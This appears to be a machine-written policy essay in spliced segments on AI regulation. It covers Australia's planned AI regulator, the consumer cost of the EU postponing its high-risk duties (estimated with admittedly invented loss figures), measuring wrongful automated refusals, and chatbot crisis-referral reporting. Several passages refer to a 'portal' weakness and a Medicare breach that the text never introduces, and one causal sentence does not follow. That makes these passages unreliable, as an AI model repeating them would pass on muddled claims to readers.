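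Australia plans a regulator with power to penalise developers that neglect security, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Developers would also need security controls during development and deployment, Lexie White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. These measures address the loss of control that advocates of a pause fear, and they would also protect patients who have never used a chatbot. Enforcing them will require competent staff, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents. Australia was also partly responsible for the weakness in the portal, since a criminal could have exploited the same flaw.

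### Measuring what a delay costs consumers

The European Commission expected the postponement of the high-risk duties to save companies €68 million to €204 million a year. To roughly compare consumers' losses with that saving, researchers would have to estimate how many wrongful refusals of jobs, loans or insurance the duties would have prevented, and the average loss from each. At an average loss of €300, an invented figure, the delay would cost consumers as much as it saved companies if the duties would have prevented about 227,000 to 680,000 wrongful refusals a year. At €10,000, the number would be 6,800 to 20,400.

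Regulators would first need to know how many decisions the software influences. They could then ask independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of refusals. Complaints are a poor substitute, since many people don't know that software judged them, and a hotline like New York's may lose complaints from those who do. Once Colorado's new law applies, researchers could compare samples from that state with samples from similar states to learn how many errors a safeguard prevents. They could then survey people who were wrongly refused about what they had lost, such as months of wages or extra interest on another loan.

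From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they referred users to crisis services. This figure will be useful, but a rise could mean that more users were in danger or that companies had become better at noticing. Researchers would also need the number of users and some evidence of what happened to those referred.

The most useful record of a security breach would show when it happened, when the developer discovered it and when the people affected learned of it. Australians know the detailed timeline of the Medicare breach because a senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister released it. A reporting law could require developers to publish those dates for every serious incident.
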